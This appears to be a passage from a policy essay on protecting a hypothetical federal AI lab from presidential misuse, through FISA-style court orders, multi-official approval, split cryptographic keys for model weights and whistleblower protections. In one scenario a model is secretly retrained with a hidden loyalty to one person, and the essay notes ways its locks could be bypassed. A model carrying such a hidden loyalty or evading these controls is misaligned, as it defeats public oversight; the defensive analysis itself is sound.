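The FBI then tightened its rules, and in 2024 Congress put stricter ones into law. FBI staff must now write down a reason for searching on an American and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it, and the Justice Department audits every such search. When the FBI searches for a member of Congress, it must generally notify that member and congressional leaders. Searches on Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Internal approval therefore seems to have prevented many careless searches. It would do less to stop searches that the White House wanted, because the approvers work for the president.

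Members of both parties have wanted to require a warrant for these searches. A House amendment to do so failed on a 212–212 tie in 2024 (Newsmax, *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt*, 2026). In 2025 a federal trial court became the first to hold that the Constitution requires a warrant for them unless an exception applies, and the case is on appeal (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*).

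Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions. The House also approved a three-year renewal that included review by lawyers and criminal penalties but no warrant requirement (KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026)). On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. By then Democrats were refusing to support an extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

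The law lapsed on 12 June, but collection continues until March 2027 because the judges' yearly approvals remain valid until then. In early December the government was still pressing Congress to revive the law, possibly through the annual defence bill, and the dispute over warrants was unresolved.

The director of national intelligence and the attorney general sign the yearly certifications, so it matters who the director is. Yearly approval by category would have the same weakness at an AI lab, because the president's appointees would choose the specific people targeted.

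### Which uses of the lab would need an order?

A better model for the lab is FISA's individual order, with a judge approving each sensitive use. Three kinds of use seem important enough.

The ban drafted earlier only required an agency to put its facts in writing before an analysis of a particular American. With advance approval, an agent would swear to those facts before a judge. The judge would ask whether they justified the analysis, which records the lab needed, who would see the result and when the lab would delete it. Political activity, donations and journalism could not be sufficient grounds.

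Judges already approve some cyber operations inside the United States. In 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI remove hackers' access tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. If the lab's system were used for such an operation, a judge could check which machines it would enter, what it would change and when the owners would find out.

**Mass persuasion around elections.** Congress should ban messages for a candidate or party, so a judge should not be able to authorise them. The government would need an order for campaigns with a legitimate purpose, such as correcting false information about polling places with messages fitted to each recipient. The judge would see sample messages and the rule for choosing recipients. If the government wanted to write only to one party's voters in close states, that would be strong evidence of a partisan purpose.

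Congress could also require the lab's machines to block sensitive analyses that lack a valid court order. The court would issue each order as a file listing the person, the records and the expiry date. The file would carry a digital signature that only the court's secret key can produce but that the machines can verify. The machines would also log each attempt to run an analysis. The FBI's search rules already include a crude version of this control, since its systems must leave out Section 702 data unless the user actively selects it.

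It is hard to make software recognise which requests need an order. A user could avoid naming the senator by describing her or asking about everyone on her committee. But if every American's name triggered the lock, staff would need a judge's approval even to summarise a newspaper. A second lock on the sensitive databases would be more reliable. It would stop the lab's systems from opening a person's tax, bank or phone records without an order. Profiles built from public posts would still be covered only by the first, less reliable lock.

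### The four cases

Advance approval helps most in **Case A**. To get files on senators, donors and reporters, the White House would need an agent willing to swear to facts about each person, an attorney general willing to approve and a judge willing to agree. A president could keep firing attorneys general until one approved, but could not fire the judge. The Page case shows that a false or incomplete application can still succeed. But an official who lied would have committed a crime and left a signed record of it, and doing this for hundreds of reporters would require many such officials.

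**Case B** depends on how well the software recognises political messages. If it recognises them, the system stays locked. If the White House called the messages public information, it would at least need to show them to a judge before sending them. In the 2026 dispute over the border agency's advertisements, most of the ads had already aired by the time a judge saw the case.

Requiring a judge's order would do little to prevent **Case C**. Drafting a court filing or analysing a property deal looks like the work that the lab would do for government lawyers every day, and a judge could not review all of it. Nobody would apply for an order in Case C either, because no facts could make that use lawful. The requirement would matter only if the lab searched private records about the president's opponent in the lawsuit.

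The lock would not prevent **Case D**, because it only checks requests to a finished model. Congress could make the lab seek approval for each major training run, but a judge would learn little from an application that left out the hidden loyalty, and experts do not yet have a test that can reliably rule out such loyalties. The people who trained the model might also have built the lock.

### Can judges approve acts that are not searches?

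The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", meaning real disputes between parties. In 1793 the Supreme Court justices refused to answer a list of legal questions from President Washington, and federal courts still do not give advisory opinions. A judge who approves a government act with no opposing party present seems close to giving one.

Congress generally may not give judges executive or administrative duties, but search warrants are an old and accepted exception. The Supreme Court repeated that rule in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), where it upheld a law under which judges appointed independent counsels, and it pointed to warrants and wiretap applications as one-sided proceedings that judges properly handle. A year later, in *Mistretta v. United States*, it let judges sit on the commission that writes sentencing guidelines, because the work suited the judiciary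 and did not intrude on another branch. It also warned that the political branches may not borrow the judges' reputation to "cloak their work in the neutral colors of judicial action".

Cyber operations fit the exception easily, because entering someone's computer is normally a search. Analysing a named American probably fits too if the lab uses private records, although the government maintains that looking through information it lawfully holds is not a new search. Persuasion doesn't fit, because sending a message is not a search. A judge who declared a government campaign nonpartisan would be doing roughly what the Supreme Court warned against in *Mistretta*.

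Congress could improve the odds by giving the judge a legal test, as FISA does, rather than asking the judge whether the use is wise. It could also appoint a lawyer to argue against the application, so that there is a real dispute. Having a board of experts decide the persuasion cases would avoid the limits on courts, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire its members.

### Delay, one-sided hearings and technical knowledge

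Officials would object that an attack can be over before a judge has read the application. FISA allows emergency use with approval afterwards, and the lock could have an override that opens it immediately when there is a threat to life and alerts the court. But if the White House already had a profile of a reporter, a judge's later refusal could not undo the disclosure. The emergency rule should therefore keep results with the investigators until the judge has ruled.

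The number of cases is a bigger practical problem. If every FBI search term on an American in 2025 had needed an order, the surveillance court would have had about 29 times as many applications as the 257 it received. Some searches would not need an order, because ODNI estimates that 786 of the terms served mainly to protect the person, such as a likely hacking victim, and many of those people would presumably consent. About 3,900 terms concerned people the FBI was already investigating, so agents should have facts ready for an application. The lab would still need more than eleven part-time judges.

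The Page case shows the danger of a court hearing only from the government. Since 2015 the FISA court has been able to appoint outside experts, and Congress has since let it appoint several in a single case, but they mostly advise on new legal questions. For the lab, Congress could require an independent advocate whenever an application named a politician, journalist or donor. This would add little work, since individual FISA orders covered only 49 American targets in 2025. The advocate could not interview the target, but could ask for evidence the application left out.

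Judges also know little about AI. In the Keith case the government argued that courts were similarly ill-equipped to assess security threats, and Justice Powell replied that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a court, there might not be good grounds for surveillance. Judges have refused technically unusual requests. In January 2025 one rejected an FBI application involving a classified technique because the application did not show that a foreign power or its agent was using each place the FBI wanted to monitor.

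But judges depend on agencies to describe their own systems. In 2011 Judge John Bates learned that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He wrote that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme for the third time in less than three years. A court overseeing the lab would need its own engineers, with the right to test the lab's systems.

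A president could also ignore the court. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without FISA orders. Phone companies cooperated, the public learned of the programme only in 2005, and in 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits. A technical lock would make this harder, because a letter from the White House would not be enough to start the lab's machines. But whoever controlled the machines could remove the lock, unless removing it required keys held by several people.

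## Does it help to require several officials to agree?

Requiring two people to act together is an old precaution against one dishonest or careless person. Nobody else had to agree when Vernon Acree of the IRS passed tax information to the Nixon White House. Congress could try to make sure that nobody at a federal AI lab had that much freedom, and it could do so in three ways:

- **Concurrence requirement.** An action is valid only if two or more named officials approve it. The lab's director and its general counsel might both have to sign before anyone analysed a senator's records.
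- **Voting rule.** A board makes the decision. A quorum rule sets how many members must take part, and a supermajority rule asks for more votes than a bare majority.
- **Two-person rule.** A physical or technical arrangement prevents any one person from acting alone, as with a safe that has two locks and two keyholders.

Staff who are willing to break the law can ignore a concurrence requirement or a voting rule. A two-person rule stops a lone lawbreaker, but not two people who want to go ahead. How well each design works also depends on what happens to people who refuse.

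### The Saturday Night Massacre

In October 1973, several officials in a row had to decide whether to carry out an order from President Nixon. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, had demanded the White House tapes, and an appeals court had ordered Nixon to surrender them. Nixon instead offered written summaries, which a senator would check against the recordings. Cox refused, and on Saturday 20 October Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire him.

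Richardson had promised the Senate that he would dismiss Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties", so he refused to fire him and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The order then passed to the third-ranking official, Solicitor General Robert Bork, who fired Cox that evening. Bork thought the president had the right to give the order. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had encouraged him to stay so that someone could run the department.

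Two refusals delayed Nixon by a few hours. No law required the three men to agree, but such a law would work much the same way if the president could replace anyone who refused.

The public reaction constrained Nixon far more. Hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington, members of the House introduced impeachment resolutions, and within three days Nixon's lawyer told the court that the president would hand over the tapes. On 1 November the administration named a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. A new regulation provided that Nixon would not dismiss him without the agreement of a group of congressional leaders. Jaworski won the July 1974 Supreme Court ruling that forced Nixon to release the most damaging recordings. Singh (2018) judges in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* that Nixon won in the short term but that the crisis "irreparably weakened his presidency".

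People could react to the departures because the White House announced them the same night. At an AI lab the order might be classified, and a director who resigned over it might be unable to say why. Officials also cannot count on an outcry. When the prosecutor Erik Siebert left under pressure in 2025, his successor obtained two indictments within weeks, and no independent prosecutor was appointed.

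### How replacement changes the odds

A small calculation illustrates how much the president's power to replace officials matters. The numbers are assumptions, since nobody knows how often officials would refuse.

Suppose five officials must all approve a request, and each would independently refuse an improper one with probability 30%. The chance that all five approve an improper request is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one refuses about 83% of the time. If the president replaces each refuser once, with someone who refuses only 5% of the time, the chance that any one post ends in refusal is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. The chance that at least one of the five posts does so is then about 7%.

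A president could also choose compliant people from the start. If each of the five refuses only 5% of the time, the request fails 23% of the time, even if the president never fires anyone. Singh warns that a concurrence rule might encourage presidents to appoint "hacks, relatives and so on" to the posts that matter.

These figures leave out timing, which can favour the officials. Suppose the White House wants targeted election messages (case B) three weeks before the vote, and the law bars newly appointed officials from approving sensitive uses for 30 days. Replacements couldn't approve anything sensitive before the vote, so the chance of stopping the messages would stay at 83%. The waiting period would help less against files on journalists (case A), because the president could wait 30 days. The president could still fire the officials, so the waiting period isn't removal protection, but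 a president's lawyers would probably call it a penalty for using the removal power.

Publicity can make a president more reluctant to fire officials. If he would fire one official for refusing but give up if two refused, the request fails about 49% of the time, seven times as often as when he doesn't mind how many people he fires. Congress could increase this reluctance by requiring the lab to announce within a day any dismissal of an official whose approval is needed, even if the reason stayed secret.

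The 83% figure also depends on the five officials deciding separately. If they all wait for the attorney general's opinion and follow it, the chance of a refusal drops to 30%. Executive Order 14215 makes this more likely by binding federal employees to the attorney general's legal opinions. If the president can replace only four of the five, the request fails about 34% of the time instead of 7%.

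Requiring more signatures also blocks more legitimate requests. If each official mistakenly refuses 2% of them, requiring five signatures would block nearly one in ten. An official with a veto can also refuse to sign until they get something unrelated, such as a bigger budget.

### Boards and empty seats

A board can make it slower to replace fired officials. When the head of an agency leaves, the Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 usually lets the president name an acting replacement without a Senate vote. The act does not cover the members of most boards that run independent agencies, so if the president fires a member, the seat normally stays empty until the Senate confirms someone.

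Quorum and supermajority rules make use of this delay. The Congressional Research Service explains that a quorum rule gives the Senate some control over whether a board can act, because the Senate can decline to confirm new members. If the president's party holds a bare majority of the seats, a supermajority rule requires at least one member from the other side to agree.

Courts enforce quorum rules, which set how many members a board needs to act. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, needs three members to decide cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that two members could not use the board's powers, although they had already decided almost 600 cases. In January 2025 President Trump fired a member, Gwynne Wilcox, which again left the board with too few members. It could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed new members that December.

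Suppose Congress gives the lab a five-member board with at most three members from one party, and requires four votes for sensitive uses. After *Slaughter* the president could fire the two members from the other party, but the remaining three could not produce four votes, so the firings would block the request. This works only if the law requires four votes even when seats are vacant. The law would also need to prohibit sensitive uses while the board lacks a quorum. If the board's powers passed to the director instead, the president would have a reason to empty the board.

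The president could still get around the rule with help from the Senate. Since a September 2025 rule change, the Senate majority has been able to confirm dozens of lower-ranking nominees in a single vote. A president could also fill the other party's seats with people who belong to it in name only. And requiring four votes out of five is a weaker check than requiring all five. If each official has the same 30% chance of refusing and none is replaced, the request fails 47% of the time under the four-vote rule, compared with 83% when all five must agree.

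### Two keys and one president

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest two-person rules in government. At least two authorised people must be present when anyone works on a weapon, and both must understand the task well enough to notice a wrong step. U.S. Air Force doctrine combines this rule with permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In the old Titan II missile silos, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*).

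However, according to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a president's order to launch nuclear missiles is carried out. The president proves his identity with a code on a card he carries. A command centre turns the order into a message of about 150 characters and sends it to the launch crews. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew has "voted" to launch. Two votes launch the missiles, so three of the five crews could refuse without stopping the launch. If each crew independently had a 30% chance of refusing, at least four would refuse only about 3% of the time. The officers also have little basis for refusing, because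 they don't know why the president gave the order.

The nuclear rules were designed to work this way. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and never otherwise. The rules guard against a rogue officer, an intruder or an accident. Sole presidential authority was meant to keep the decision out of the military's hands, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) says the system exists "to speedily enable, not block" a president's order.

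A lab that copied nuclear practice would therefore be well protected against a spy or a disloyal engineer, but hardly at all against the president. AI companies already use such rules. Anthropic, for example, said in 2025 that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model, mainly to prevent theft. That rule would have caught an engineer in Acree's position, but not two engineers acting on the director's instructions.

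Many nuclear powers, though not the United States, give a defence chief or the head of the general staff an important role in the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

### Can such a rule bind the president?

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed a concurrence rule for a nuclear first strike. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The rule would not apply if the country was already under attack. It was meant partly to put refusal by officers "on firm legal footing". A House bill introduced in 2025 would similarly require the defence secretary to certify a first-strike order to Congress.

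Knight-Boyle objects that officials could argue over whether the exception applied, or that the second official might be dead or unreachable during a missile attack. These worries matter much less at an AI lab, because a request for a file on a reporter, for example, doesn't have to be met within ten minutes. Her other practical objection, that an official the president appointed is unlikely to be much of a check on him, applies fully. Singh still supports requiring concurrence, because a president who had to fire the attorney general first might reconsider. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, concedes that nothing guarantees a committed rogue president could be stopped, but argues that a statute would give the people who keep the weapons new grounds to resist.

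The constitutional objection to requiring several officials to agree comes from the same sources as *Slaughter*'s rule on firing. The Supreme Court quoted Hamilton's warning, in Federalist No. 70, against making one executive subject to "the control and co-operation of others". In the early state governments that the framers chose not to copy, most governors could act only with a council's consent. The Court also quoted Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, who thought that an able council would thwart a president and that a president with a weak one would "shelter himself under their sanction". The same could happen at the lab, where a compliant general counsel's signature could make a misuse look respectable.

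But the first Congress required several officials to agree. A 1790 law let any three of five commissioners buy back federal debt with the president's approval. Three of the five were cabinet members, and the others were the vice president and the chief justice. Roberts pointed out in *Slaughter* that the president could remove all five from the board and so remained responsible for what it did. On that reasoning, Congress can probably require several removable officials to agree, although the case was about firing officials and the Court did not consider joint approval.

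Much depends on whether the rule applies to the president or to the lab's staff. A law that forbade the president to give the lab an order without the attorney general's consent would look a lot like the old governors' councils. A law that forbade staff to start an analysis until two officials had signed would regulate how an agency that Congress created does its work. The president could fire the two officials, but their successors would have to sign too.

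A president might answer that these officials use presidential power, so the president can sign in their place. Congress could weaken that argument by asking the officials to certify facts instead of giving their approval. For example, they might certify that the person named in a request is the subject of an open investigation with a case number. A president can overrule a subordinate's judgement but can't change whether a certified fact is true, and Congress could make it a crime to knowingly sign a false certificate.

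Congress can also impose some procedures on the president personally. The covert-action law already requires the president to make a written finding, and Rudesill uses that law and FISA as models. He argues that a rule has to be in a statute because presidents can waive rules they set for themselves, such as the regulation that protected Jaworski. If Congress enacted the same protection today, requiring its own leaders to agree before the president fired a prosecutor, the law would almost certainly fail under *Slaughter*.

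A rule requiring several officials to agree would be harder to apply to military copies of the lab's models. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), most legal experts think Congress decides how the forces are structured and equipped, while the president makes "tactical and custodial decisions". A president could say that keeping the weights of a military model is a custodial decision.

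### Splitting the key to the weights

Cryptography offers a stricter version of the two-person rule. The lab would encrypt the weights and split the decryption key into shares. In a "k of n" scheme, any k of the n shares recover the key. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

The simplest case requires two shares and uses a straight line. If the secret is 7, the lab picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The first holder gets the point at step one, which is 10, the second gets 13 at step two, and the third gets 16 at step three. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can start anywhere. To require three shares, the lab uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and so on. Real systems use very large numbers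 and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that fewer shares than required reveal nothing about the secret.

Such schemes are already in use. The organisation that manages the internet's domain names keeps backups of its master key, and unlocking them requires five of seven designated people, who live in different countries.

A major advantage of split keys over signatures is that the president cannot overcome refusals by replacing officials. Suppose using the lab's key requires five of seven shares, and the president fires three holders who refuse a request. Their successors have no shares, and the four remaining holders cannot make new ones, because that also takes five. If each holder refuses with probability 30%, the request fails about 35% of the time, however many the president fires. This works only if fired holders take their shares with them, for example because each share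 needs a passphrase that only its holder knows. If the share is stored on an office computer, the successor inherits it.

The drawback is that illness, accidents or a mass resignation could lock the weights permanently, and training a replacement would be very expensive. The lab's managers would want a spare copy of the key, and whoever held it could unlock the weights without the officials' agreement.

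The scheme also offers limited protection for a model in daily use, which has to be unlocked. Staff could still ask it for a profile of a senator or a draft of the president's private lawsuit (cases A and C). An administrator might also copy the decrypted weights from the machines' memory while the model runs, unless the chips encrypt the memory too. It makes more sense to require shares for rare and dangerous steps, such as copying the weights to another site, retraining the model, or changing the software that blocks requests without a court order.

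To build the secretly loyal model of case D by retraining the lab's best model, the president's helpers would need enough holders to unlock the weights. But honest holders might agree, because the application would describe an ordinary update. To catch this, some of the holders would have to be engineers with time to inspect the training data and code, just as the nuclear rule requires that both people be able to spot a wrong step.

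### Who could hold a share?

The most obvious candidates outside the president's control are members of Congress, but the Supreme Court has ruled them out three times. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the attorney general had let a foreign student stay in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to reverse this, as a statute allowed. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal position only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, could not decide which federal spending to cut, because Congress can remove him and an official under its control may not execute the laws.

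The third case is the closest to a shared key. Congress had handed Washington's two airports to a regional authority on condition that a board of nine members of Congress, supposedly serving as individual airport users, could veto its main decisions. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Court struck the board down. If the veto was an executive power, agents of Congress could not hold it, and if it was a legislative power, Congress had to use it by passing a bill. A committee chair whose agreement was required to use the lab would have much the same veto. Even a seat without a vote may be unconstitutional, since in 1993 an appeals court held that officers of the House and Senate could not sit on the Federal Election Commission as non-voting members.

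A judge could hold a share, within the limits on what judges may approve. It would be harder to give one to a private person, such as a university's security expert. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant federal authority must be an officer appointed in the way the Constitution requires. A private person's veto over the government's own model seems like significant authority.

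Congress could reduce that problem by leaving the holder no discretion. It could require the holder to release the share when someone presents specified documents, such as a judge's order and two signed certificates, and forbid release otherwise. *Kendall v. United States*, the 1838 case about the postmaster general, suggests that the president can't override a duty like that. But the holder couldn't refuse a request merely because it looked suspicious, so the protection would depend on how carefully Congress chose the documents.

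The remaining candidates work in the executive branch. Senior appointees would be poor choices, even outside the lab, because the president can fire them too, as President Trump did with the head of the National Archives in February 2025. Career staff in several departments would be better, since the president would have to pressure people who report to different superiors, and one of them might reveal it. They would be useful only if they could refuse without losing their jobs, or were willing to lose them.

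## Can staff refuse an unlawful order, or report it safely?

The career officials who might hold a key share and the engineers who run the lab's machines could stop a misuse by refusing to take part. Whether they could refuse and keep their jobs depends partly on who employs them.

### Civil servants

Most federal civil servants have a statutory right to refuse an unlawful order. Section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5 of the US Code forbids an agency to punish an employee for "refusing to obey an order that would require the individual to violate a law". Congress extended this protection to rules and regulations in 2017, after a State Department official, Timothy Rainey, lost his case. He had refused to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor because he thought this broke the government's purchasing regulations, and an appeals court held that "law" meant only statutes.

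An engineer told to write messages for the president's party (case B) could cite the Hatch Act of 1939, which bars federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election. One told to help with the president's private lawsuit (case C) could cite an ethics regulation on the misuse of government property. The Privacy Act might justify refusing to build a file on a reporter (case A), but its exception for law enforcement makes relying on it risky. No statute specifically forbids training a model to serve one person (case D), so refusing would have a weak legal basis until Congress enacted a ban.

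The engineer also has to be right about the law. The section protects people only if the order they refuse would actually require a violation, so it doesn't cover an honest mistake. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, has generally expected employees to obey first and complain afterwards, unless obeying would be dangerous or do irreparable harm. If the order was lawful, the agency can fire the engineer for insubordination. People who report misconduct have more room for error, because the law protects anyone who "reasonably believes" the information shows a violation.

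But an engineer who obeys and then reports has still built the file. Congress could protect any reasonable refusal at the lab, or let staff delay a sensitive task for two or three days while a lawyer outside the chain of command checks it. A partial model is the law for nuclear workers, which protects a worker who refuses to break the nuclear safety statutes, provided the worker has told the employer what is illegal about the task.

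The civil service law also does not cover the FBI, the CIA or the NSA, and the president can exclude any other agency whose main function is foreign intelligence. He can exclude particular posts too, by finding that "conditions of good administration" warrant it, as long as he does so before the agency acts against the employee. A president who planned to misuse the lab could exclude its staff first, so Congress would need to write the right to refuse into the lab's own statute.

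### Soldiers, intelligence officers and contractors

Soldiers have a duty to refuse some orders. Military law punishes disobedience to a lawful order, but a soldier who commits a crime cannot plead obedience if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, although he said he had followed orders. In doubtful cases, courts presume an order is lawful. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia. A military judge ruled that the order was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

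An unlawful order to run a model over a database is harder to recognize than an unlawful order to shoot villagers, because a soldier at the lab might see only a case number. Even reminding soldiers that they can refuse unlawful orders has become risky. When six Democratic members of Congress did so in a video in November 2025, President Trump called it "seditious behavior". Prosecutors tried to indict them, but a grand jury refused.

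The main laws protecting intelligence officers from reprisals cover disclosures and do not mention refusing an order. A 1998 law lets an officer report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, the official who audits and investigates an agency from inside. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to pass it to Congress's intelligence committees. Officers who suffer reprisals mostly have to rely on reviews inside the intelligence agencies, though courts sometimes help. In November 2026 a federal appeals court left in place a ruling that lets CIA officers appeal dismissals that they blame on their diversity work, as Varona (2026) reports in *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*.

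If Congress modeled the lab on the nuclear weapons laboratories, contractors' employees would staff it. Such employees can report lawbreaking on a federal contract to Congress or an inspector general. If they are punished for reporting and the agency provides no remedy, they can ask for a jury trial, which civil servants usually cannot get directly. But the law that protects them exempts work for the intelligence agencies and, like the intelligence laws, does not mention refusing an unlawful order.

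### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

On 25 July 2019 President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a likely election opponent, and Biden's son. The White House was holding back $391 million in military aid to Ukraine at the time. Officials moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for highly classified material.

A CIA officer who had not been on the call heard about it from colleagues. He first raised it through the CIA's chief lawyer, who told White House lawyers, whose own conduct was partly in question. On 12 August he filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Atkinson found it credible and urgent, and on 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.

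Maguire had seven days to give the complaint to Congress, but he consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The department advised that the complaint did not concern an "intelligence activity" and that the president was not a member of the intelligence community, so the law did not require Maguire to forward it. On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. The White House released the aid two days later. Congress received the complaint on 25 September, after press reports and a subpoena. The House impeached the president in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

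The disclosure probably stopped the scheme. Ukraine never announced the investigations, and the president had reportedly learned of the complaint before he released the aid. However, members of both parties had also been pressing him to release it.

The people involved suffered for it. Two days after the acquittal, the White House removed Alexander Vindman, an army officer on its staff who had testified, and his twin brother, who had not. Trump fired Atkinson in April. Conservative media circulated a name said to be the whistleblower's, and the whistleblower's lawyers reported threats to his safety. After returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked the security clearances of Vindman and of Mark Zaid, one of those lawyers.

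The Justice Department's argument would apply well to misuse of the lab, because the White House would again be giving the orders and could deny that election messages or a private lawsuit were intelligence work. Congress has since given the inspector general the final say on what counts as urgent, but complaints can still be delayed. A complaint filed in May 2025 against Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, reached congressional leaders only in February 2026. Her office denied stalling it, and the inspector general's office had not found the main allegation credible.

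### The office and the board that enforce these rights

A civil servant who suffers a reprisal can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to reverse the punishment. If the office declines to act, the employee can take the case to the Board without it, and then to an appeals court.

In February 2025 President Trump fired the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Board granted Dellinger's request to temporarily reinstate nearly 6,000 Agriculture Department employees before he gave up his court fight over his firing. The Board then went months in 2025 without enough members to decide cases. By spring 2026 it had two members, both Republicans, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Immigration Judge Firings Upheld in Boost for Trump Worker Cuts*.

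Those two members greatly reduced the Board's reach in March 2026, when they dismissed the appeals of two supervising immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch. The Justice Department had fired both without the procedures the civil service law requires. The Board held that the Constitution lets the executive fire inferior officers at will unless they have limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, according to MSPB's *Case Report for March 27, 2026* (2026). Employees may still ask the Board to decide whether they are protected, so an agency cannot avoid the Board merely by invoking the Constitution.

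In *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges*, Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) object that the Board gave weight to the importance of immigration policy, and warn that this approach could also strip government lawyers, drug reviewers and environmental scientists of protection. The same reasoning would easily apply to an engineer who leads training runs at a frontier lab. The Board's own administrative judges also fear losing protection. In a brief to the appeals court, the Merit Systems Protection Board Professional Association (2026) argued that this would harm every federal employee's rights, because these judges hear employees' cases first.

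The full appeals court agreed in June to review the decision, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*. Meanwhile, some fired immigration judges have had more success in ordinary courts. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, and Foretek (2026), in *Fired Immigration Judge's Bias Suit Can Proceed*, reported in December that judges had let such cases go ahead.

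The Office of Special Counsel claims some of the strongest results in its history in *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026*, an article Baldis wrote on its behalf. Critics point to its handling of a Hatch Act complaint against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over his remarks at a campaign rally. *OSC Produced No Records Supporting Closure of Hegseth Hatch Act Complaint* (The Steady State, 2026) reports that the office closed the complaint a day after receiving it. The Steady State, which filed the complaint, obtained no record of any analysis. In its closure letter, the office said it had confirmed that the government was reimbursed for a share of Hegseth's travel costs.

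FBI employees report reprisals to offices inside the Justice Department. One of them, the Office of Professional Responsibility, shrank from 29 people to 16 after January 2025, according to Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar*. CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%* puts the office's staff at 18 and reports that it received 50 new complaints of reprisals against FBI whistleblowers in fiscal 2026. The office also closed 41 such matters, so it is still working.

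Federal employees seem to have become much less confident that they can report a violation without retaliation. *Slaughter's Silence* (2026), by the law professor Bednar, cites a recent survey in which 22.5% felt confident, compared with 72% in 2024, though the two surveys worded the question differently.

### Schedule Policy/Career

The government has also created Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career jobs with fewer protections. On 3 June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 employees into it, according to Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*. They hold more than 4,800 kinds of position, 97% of which are at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. The administration first expected to move about 50,000 employees. Wagner (2026) reports in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that in August agencies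 were already advertising more jobs in the category or planning for them.

These employees can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or dismissal to the Board (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* adds that the new rules rescind a 2024 guarantee of appeals for employees reclassified against their will. The statute that protects whistleblowers and employees who refuse unlawful orders also excludes posts with a "policy-making" character. The president has told agencies to write their own rules against the same reprisals, but an employee would then have to complain to the agency that punished them.

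The government defends the change on grounds of accountability. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* describes it as essential to "democratic self-government by an elected President". It says barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter think they could remove a serious underperformer. It also promises that agencies will fill the jobs on merit, not political affiliation. Trump has argued that the old protections let a "deep state" resist his agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*.

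The complaint about slow dismissals is fair, and it would matter at a lab where one careless engineer could leak the model weights. But an employee would also use an independent appeal to prove that the alleged misconduct was a refusal to break the law. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, notes that the grounds for swift removal include "subversion of presidential directives", which is how a White House might describe such a refusal.

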